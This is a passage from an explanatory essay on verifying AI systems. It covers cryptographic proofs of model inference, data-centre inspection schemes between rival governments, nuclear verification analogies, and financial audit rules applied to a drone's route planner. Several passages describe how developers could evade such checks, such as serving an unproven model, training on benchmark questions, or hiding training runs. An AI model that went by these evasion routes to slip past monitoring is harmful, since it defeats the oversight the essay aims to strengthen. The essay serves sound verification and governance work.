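The times are rough, because the researchers used different hardware and most figures are scaled from runs of a different length. FlashProve's figure is also an average over 24 requests that it proves together. Of the two fastest systems, only Sable can handle long texts, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

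FlashProve needs about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary software to process the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Few companies would accept that overhead for every reply, but an audit needs proofs of far fewer replies. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 chip could prove the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 78 minutes. The auditor could check each proof in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, without a graphics chip.

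The software is not ready for routine use. *Beyond Training* (2026), published two months before FlashProve, found that proofs of this kind still required research and development and that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services. Its researchers proved the protocol sound in Lean, a proof-checking language, but that proof does not cover the fast checking program that most people would run. Proofs of training are further from routine use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 512-token sample on a 13-billion-parameter model, and a frontier training run uses trillions of tokens.

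An owner can avoid most of the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the owner commits to a record of the whole computation and the client checks a random sample of it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run on the same kind of model. But the client receives the weights included in the sample, so the method is poorly suited to models whose weights are a trade secret.

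### What a valid proof leaves open

The drone's maker could use these tools for the route planner. South and colleagues proved answers from a network with 19,800 parameters in 3.1 seconds each. If the planner is about that size, proving 300 routes would take about 16 minutes. The power company would then know that the committed planner produced those routes, but not whether the 300 jobs were a good test, because the proof would be just as valid if the maker had chosen jobs that rarely went near a no-fly zone.

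As in an enclave audit, the auditor should therefore choose the jobs after the maker has committed to the planner. Choosing late does not help with a public benchmark, because the developer can train a model on the questions before committing to it. South and colleagues point out that such a model would pass every cryptographic check and still be bad.

A proof of a score also does not show that customers are using the committed model. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen case: a company could tune a model for safety, publish the results, and then serve the untuned version because it performs better. Customers can ask for a proof that the committed weights give the answer they received. The company computes this proof afterwards, so it shows that the company has a model that can give the answer, not that this model gave it.

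Even an honest company may fail such a challenge, because proof systems use whole numbers while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding depends on the hardware and on which requests a chip processes together. According to Solberg, the top-ranked next token differed between FlashProve's whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version and none matched at every position. A looser test would accept more honest replies, but also more replies from a substitute model.

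A company could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version. Solberg found that two converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, though the conversion might affect refusals differently. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the commercial service unchanged and checks random samples of its computation, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

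Finally, a proof covers only the models that the owner has committed to. A company could prove that one model is harmless while training a more dangerous one elsewhere. This gap does not affect the power company, since planners that are never used on its drones cannot harm it. But governments that want to limit dangerous AI would have to monitor computers as well as models.

### Re-running logged work on a guarded cluster

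Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for two rival governments to check each other's data centres without seeing each other's secrets. Suppose they have agreed to run only approved models. The check would have four steps:

1. **Record.** The inspecting government fits a small device called a tap to the network links of each group of servers. The tap computes digests of all the traffic and sends out only the digests. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
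2. **Challenge.** The inspectors choose some digests at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed-off cluster inside the data centre, and fails the challenge if the data are missing or give a different digest.
3. **Re-run.** The cluster contains at least three sets of computers: one that the owner trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. Each repeats the recorded work from the logged inputs, compares the result with the logged output and checks that the model is on the approved list.
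4. **Release.** If all three agree, a short verdict leaves the cluster. It might contain only the digests that the inspectors asked about.

The recomputation has to match the original exactly, including its rounding, so the owner logs the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together. Cankaya reproduced the rounding of one small model this way, which avoids the mismatch that affects FlashProve.

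Cankaya claims that the two governments need no mutually trusted chips. The owner would notice if the inspectors' computer leaked the weights in its verdict, because the owner receives a copy of everything the computer sends and can compare it with the correct verdict. The inspectors can use fast commercial chips they do not trust, as long as they withhold the owner's claimed output from the chips, so that a compromised chip cannot copy it and has to do the computation. The two sides need to agree only on simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

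The design relies instead on physical security, because if the owner ran a hidden cable past a tap, the logs would be incomplete but every check would still pass. Guards or sensors have to monitor who enters the building, what they touch, the taps' cabling, the outer perimeter and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya assumes that someone has installed the equipment correctly and does not explain how two hostile governments would arrange that. How to supply power securely to the sealed cluster is also an open question.

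Both sides would also need rules for failures. A mismatch might mean that the owner cheated or that a cosmic ray flipped a bit, and inspectors who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The inspectors could also program their computer to give a wrong verdict as a way to signal a single bit of secret information, so the governments would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

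Cankaya would replace the sealed cluster with zero-knowledge proofs if they became good enough, and estimates what proofs made with zkLLM could achieve. For a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, 100 more chips making proofs would let inspectors check about 11,000 requests a day. If all of those passed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

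Still, 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests. If the owner broke the rules on only 1,000 requests a day, the inspectors would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of checking one on any given day, and about a 1 in 5 chance over a year. Random checks are much better at exposing a large secret project than at exposing a few dangerous conversations. Faster proofs would help, since at FlashProve's speed a single chip could prove about 9,000 requests a day at 1,024 tokens each.

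### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that a warhead is real without its owner revealing how it works. Cankaya cites two American systems, CIVET and TRIS, which analyse radiation from the object inside a closed device and show the inspectors only a verdict. The inspecting country and the owner must both trust the device's electronics. According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals can trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

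Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method in which inspectors send neutrons through an object into non-electronic detectors that accumulate a count. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 700 at another. The owner loads 700 into the first detector and 300 into the second. After the test both show about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at the first point, that detector shows about 1,150.

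An owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a template, a warhead they accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The owner prepares a set of detectors for each object, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use with which. If the owner has loaded one set to suit a fake, there is a 50% chance each round that the inspectors will use it on the template and see the wrong totals. After five rounds, a cheating owner has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

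The starting counts work like a commitment in a cryptographic proof, and the inspectors' random choice works like the random numbers. The method has a similar gap, because a country whose ten declared warheads all pass may have hidden an eleventh. A model is easier to hide than a warhead, since anyone with the weights can copy them onto a few disks.

### What governments could verify now

Rival governments would want evidence close to Brundage and colleagues' highest AI Assurance Level, which leaves the least to trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey that the University of Oxford published in July 2025, judged which agreements about AI governments could check at that time, and which they could check after five years of serious effort:

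| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

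The forecast for data centres depends on hardware that governments have yet to install. One scheme in the survey needs special-purpose devices in each data centre, as well as a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run private computations. These correspond roughly to Cankaya's taps and sealed cluster. Cankaya wants governments to be able to deploy such a system within weeks or months using existing components, but no working system has yet met this design goal.

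Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train a large model across many small data centres and that a treaty may have to cover military secrets. Their forecast is therefore more credible than one that assumed cooperative governments and a few large sites. Inspectors would still need another way to find undeclared data centres. The survey suggests satellite images and intelligence work, which can reveal large investments in computing and power but are less likely to expose a small site.

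## Writing the audit opinion when something was not examined

By the end of the audit, the drone's auditor has read the flight software, tested the route planner inside protected hardware and relied on a US laboratory for the navigation unit. The power company wants to know whether the drone stays out of no-fly zones as often as its maker claims. The auditor has to answer and disclose that nobody on the team saw inside the navigation unit. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company's records are missing or a foreign affiliate refuses to give access to its accounts, and they have detailed rules for it.

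### Material and pervasive gaps

The international rule is ISA 705, which South Africa's audit regulator (IRBA) publishes as *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*. The American equivalent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) *AS 3105*. Both describe missing evidence as a limitation on the scope of the audit, and the auditor's response depends on whether the gap is material and whether it is pervasive. A gap is material if an error hidden in it could matter to people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if the possible error is not confined to particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or is fundamental to understanding them.

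| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts with a stated exception. In a disclaimer, the auditor refuses to give an opinion. An adverse opinion is a finding that the accounts are wrong, so missing evidence alone never leads to one. ISA 705 gives two examples of missing evidence, both involving a company that denies the auditor access to an investment. The auditor qualifies the opinion when the investment is one foreign associate among many assets, and disclaims when it is a joint venture worth over 90% of the group's net assets.

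Before doing either, the auditor tries to fill the gap with another procedure. If that supplies enough evidence, there is no scope limitation. For example, an auditor who cannot read the planner's source code but has run the planner on 300 simulated flights can support its failure rate without reservation. If the company's managers are blocking the work, the auditor must ask them to stop and, if they refuse, tell the board. Under the stricter American standard, auditors ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly limits the audit.

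In a qualified opinion under ISA 705, the auditor states that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects of" the matter they could not examine. ISA 705 and AS 3105 both reject "subject to" as too weak. AS 3105 also rejects an exception for "the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because it describes the restriction rather than what may be wrong with the accounts. An auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the procedures they carried out, since the list might overshadow the disclaimer. They must still report any errors they know about.

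Under ISA 705, an auditor may, in extremely rare cases, have to disclaim an opinion despite having enough evidence about each of several uncertainties, because the uncertainties could interact. The drone's failure calculation raises a similar problem. In the original design, the planner and the monitor each met their contracts, but a shared navigation fault made the overall claim false.

### Carve-out and inclusive reports

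Financial auditors also have rules for suppliers. An employer that hires a payroll company needs evidence that the company handles the money properly, so the payroll company's auditor writes a report for all the company's customers. The payroll company may in turn depend on another company's data centre. The international standard for these reports, ISAE 3402, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), allows two methods of dealing with the data centre.

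Under the **inclusive method**, the auditor also examines the supplier's controls. This is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it. Under the **carve-out method**, the report describes what the supplier does but excludes its controls from the audit. The auditor must state this exclusion and still examines how the payroll company monitors its supplier, for instance by reading another auditor's report on the supplier. In US reports, the company must also list the types of controls it expects the supplier to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*.

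The drone's auditor has in effect carved out the navigation unit. An inclusive audit would need the supplier's consent and perhaps export licences.

A carve-out does not require a qualified opinion. The auditor can give a clean opinion on everything that remains, so a reader who sees only the opinion may not notice the exclusion. Carve-outs can also occur at several levels of a supply chain. The laboratory left out another company's signal-processing library, and the drone's auditor left out the navigation unit, so neither opinion covers the library. The power company should follow each exclusion until it finds someone who examined the part, or learns that nobody did.

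ISAE 3402 restricts when a company can narrow an audit that has already begun. Switching to a carve-out may be reasonable if the company cannot arrange access to its supplier, but it is not reasonable to drop a subject because the auditor is likely to criticise it. The drone's maker could reasonably exclude the unit because the US government refused a licence, but not because the laboratory reported a fault.

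### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors use a qualification to tell readers where evidence is missing. AI auditors also need to tell readers how thorough the examination was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this, and want auditors to state the level in every report.

| Level | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Who audits | Rough cost |
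|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months, mainly black-box access | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate: months, with grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | About $1 million or more |
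| AAL-3, high: several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception by several parties together; tampered monitoring or hardware | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

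Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit by some other industries' standards, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.

"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. It estimated that the methods might be ready in early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if significant investment began soon. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system, process or decision. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is a step towards that, but Anthropic still withholds some material. If export law bars an auditor from part of a system, the audit would also fall short of AAL-3, however strong the rest of the evidence.

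An audit's AAL measures the auditor's effort and access, not the company's safety. An AAL-2 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, and an AAL-1 audit could find no problems at a company that is hiding them.

### When the owner refuses access

If a company refuses access "without adequate justification", Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it (an adverse inference), with an independent arbiter to settle disputes. They describe this as consistent with ISA 705 and AS 3105, but those standards support a milder response. A financial auditor who is denied evidence declines to vouch for the accounts and may reassess the risk of fraud, but does not conclude that the accounts are false.

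A supplier's refusal to allow an inspection is evidence of a flaw only if suppliers with flawed components are more likely to refuse than those with sound ones. Suppose 20 of 100 suppliers have a seriously flawed navigation unit and know it. If 80% of them refuse an inspection, but only 20% of the other 80 suppliers do, then 16 suppliers with a flawed unit refuse and so do 16 with a sound one. A refusal therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 50%. If export law forces all 100 to refuse, the chance stays at 20%, because both groups refuse at the same rate.

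An adverse inference is unfair when the law really does forbid access. But the auditor still lacks evidence, so even a blameless owner should not get a clean opinion. ISA 705 takes this approach. It gives a government's indefinite seizure of accounting records as an example of a limitation beyond a company's control, and the auditor must still qualify the opinion or disclaim one.

Companies could also use the law as an excuse. The supplier of the navigation unit might cite export control without ever applying for a licence, or refuse even a US laboratory with no foreign staff. The auditor should ask what the law allowed and whether the owner offered it. If the owner turned down every lawful alternative, an adverse inference is reasonable. The drone's maker chose a supplier whose unit few people may inspect. It shouldn't expect the power company to accept less evidence because of that choice,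 although the choice isn't evidence of a fault.

### How long an opinion lasts

Under ISAE 3402, a report on how well controls worked ordinarily covers at least six months. The auditor must warn readers about the risk of applying the findings to later periods, and has no duty to keep checking after signing. These rules suit a payroll company better than an AI company, whose systems can change enough within days or weeks to make an audit misleading.

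Brundage and colleagues propose live certification. Each certificate would name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model, and define which changes count as material. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident, and monitor the running service automatically. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

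The drone's auditor can be more precise:

| Change | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|
| A new version of the planner, even to fix a bug | Lapses until the planner completes a new set of 300 flights |
| A new value in the settings file | Lapses until the auditor has checked it |
| New firmware or a new processor in the navigation unit | Lapses until the laboratory has reviewed the unit again |
| A higher speed limit | Lapses until the auditor has recalculated when the monitor must step in |
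| New office software for viewing inspection photographs | None |

The 300 flights take about four days on one simulator. If the maker ships a new planner every three weeks and starts testing only on the day of release, the drones will fly without a valid opinion about a fifth of the time. The maker can avoid this by testing each version before shipping it.

### What published evaluation reports leave out

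AI evaluators seldom give readers this much information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports published since 2023 by AI developers and outside evaluators. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, usually in general terms. Only 7 stated what access, computing power or time the evaluators had, and only 3 covered how the evaluators were chosen or what conflicts of interest they had. None gave the conditions that would make its findings obsolete. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that openly justified having no outside review would get full marks for that item.

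Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that only 2 required or recommended that evaluators disclose their access and resources.

Missing details can change what a result means. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three companies' safety reports from spring 2025. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of virology skills, the same as the earlier o1. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers required every correct answer, o3 scored higher than o1, 44% to 35%. OpenAI's report named the format but did not explain how it might affect the result.

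Reed and colleagues compared the reports with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard published in August 2025, after the reports came out. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and none of the reports met the other seven. No report specified, for example, what evidence would show that its conclusions were wrong. Reed and colleagues had deliberately chosen some of the most detailed reports available, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

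STREAM suits closed components because a developer can withhold a dangerous detail and still meet a criterion if an outside party attests to it. Two later proposals cover AI evaluations more generally. *EvalCards* (2025) addresses a weakness of model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models. These cards need not link each claimed ability to the test and settings behind it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that draws on published results and scores how completely developers have reported them. The paper warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high documentation score as evidence of a rigorous evaluation.

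### A model opinion for the drone

Suppose the maker has repaired the drone's design by adding a second position source, a camera that recognises landmarks, and a better monitor. The auditor could then write the following opinion, with shortened digests:

> We audited the maker's claim that the drone enters a no-fly zone on at most 1 flight in 10,000, in winds up to 10 metres per second and with a current map of zones. In our opinion, the claim is true of the versions listed below, except for the possible effects of our not examining the navigation unit. Our test results have a combined confidence of at least 85%. The supplier shows the unit's source code only to a US laboratory, and two of us would need an export licence to read it. We relied on the laboratory's data sheet, which supports an accuracy of 3 metres with a clear view of the sky. The laboratory did not review a signal-processing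 library inside the unit, and it found that the unit does not detect false satellite signals. We could not measure how often the unit reports a false position. If it does so on more than 1 flight in 2,000, the claim may be false. We read the flight software and tested the planner in protected hardware, on jobs that we chose after the maker had frozen the version. The planner headed for a no-fly zone on 0 of 300 simulated flights. The monitor stopped all 600 flights that we sent towards a zone, and the second position source exposed all 30 false positions that we fed to the drone. This opinion covers flight software 3.1, planner program 42, settings file 36 and the navigation firmware listed in the data sheet, with the monitor stepping in 51 metres from a zone. It lapses on 4 December 2027, or earlier if any of these versions changes or if the two position sources disagree by more than 3 metres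 on more than 1 flight in 4,000. The maker paid us a fixed fee and could correct factual errors in our draft, but could not change our conclusions.

The limit of 1 in 2,000 follows from the test results and the claimed intrusion rate. The tests support failure rates of 1 in 100 for the planner and 1 in 200 for the monitor, which together allow 5 intrusions in 100,000 flights. The claim allows 10, which leaves 5 for navigation faults. The second source misses at most 1 false position in 10, so the unit could mislead the drone on up to 50 flights in 100,000. Each of the three test results has 95% confidence, so their combined confidence is at least 85%.

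A stricter auditor might disclaim an opinion, because the planner and the monitor both depend on the navigation unit, so the possible effects are arguably pervasive. The case for a qualified opinion is that the laboratory read most of the unit's code and the second source limits the harm from any fault the laboratory missed. The power company can also watch for trouble by counting how often the two sources disagree. The opinion lapses if they disagree on 1 flight in 4,000, rather than 1 in 2,000, because the second source won't catch every false position.

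### If nobody examined the navigation unit

Without the laboratory's review, the auditor would have no basis for assuming that false positions are rare. If the unit misled the drone on 1 flight in 100, even the repaired design could allow about 100 intrusions in 100,000 flights, ten times the limit. The gap would be pervasive, and the wording would change:

> **Disclaimer of opinion.** The maker engaged us to audit its claim that the drone enters a no-fly zone on at most 1 flight in 10,000. We do not express an opinion on this claim, because we could not obtain enough evidence to support one. **Basis for the disclaimer.** The planner and the monitor rely on the navigation unit for the drone's position. Nobody independent of the supplier has examined the unit. The US government refused our application for an export licence, and the supplier declined a review by a US laboratory. We therefore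 do not know how often the unit reports a false position. **Other matter.** One of the four drones we bought from a dealer carried an out-of-date map of no-fly zones.

The opinion no longer mentions the planner's 300 flights, since listing successful tests could make the disclaimer look like a formality. It still reports the faulty map because the auditor has to report known problems. The basis paragraph separates the government's refusal from the supplier's, so that readers can draw an adverse inference from the supplier's refusal if they think it reasonable.

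Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the whole cannot give a clean opinion on one element in the same report. The power company therefore does not get good evidence that it might want. A separate report on the planner, with its own title and claim, would provide that evidence without weakening the disclaimer.

The maker could instead narrow its claim to: "On flights where the navigation unit is accurate to within 3 metres, the drone enters a no-fly zone on at most 1 flight in 20,000." The tests of the planner and the monitor support that figure with at least 90% confidence, so the auditor could give a clean opinion. The number looks twice as good as the original only because it leaves out every flight on which the unit fails. The auditor should therefore state the exclusion in the same sentence as the number, so that the power company sees it.
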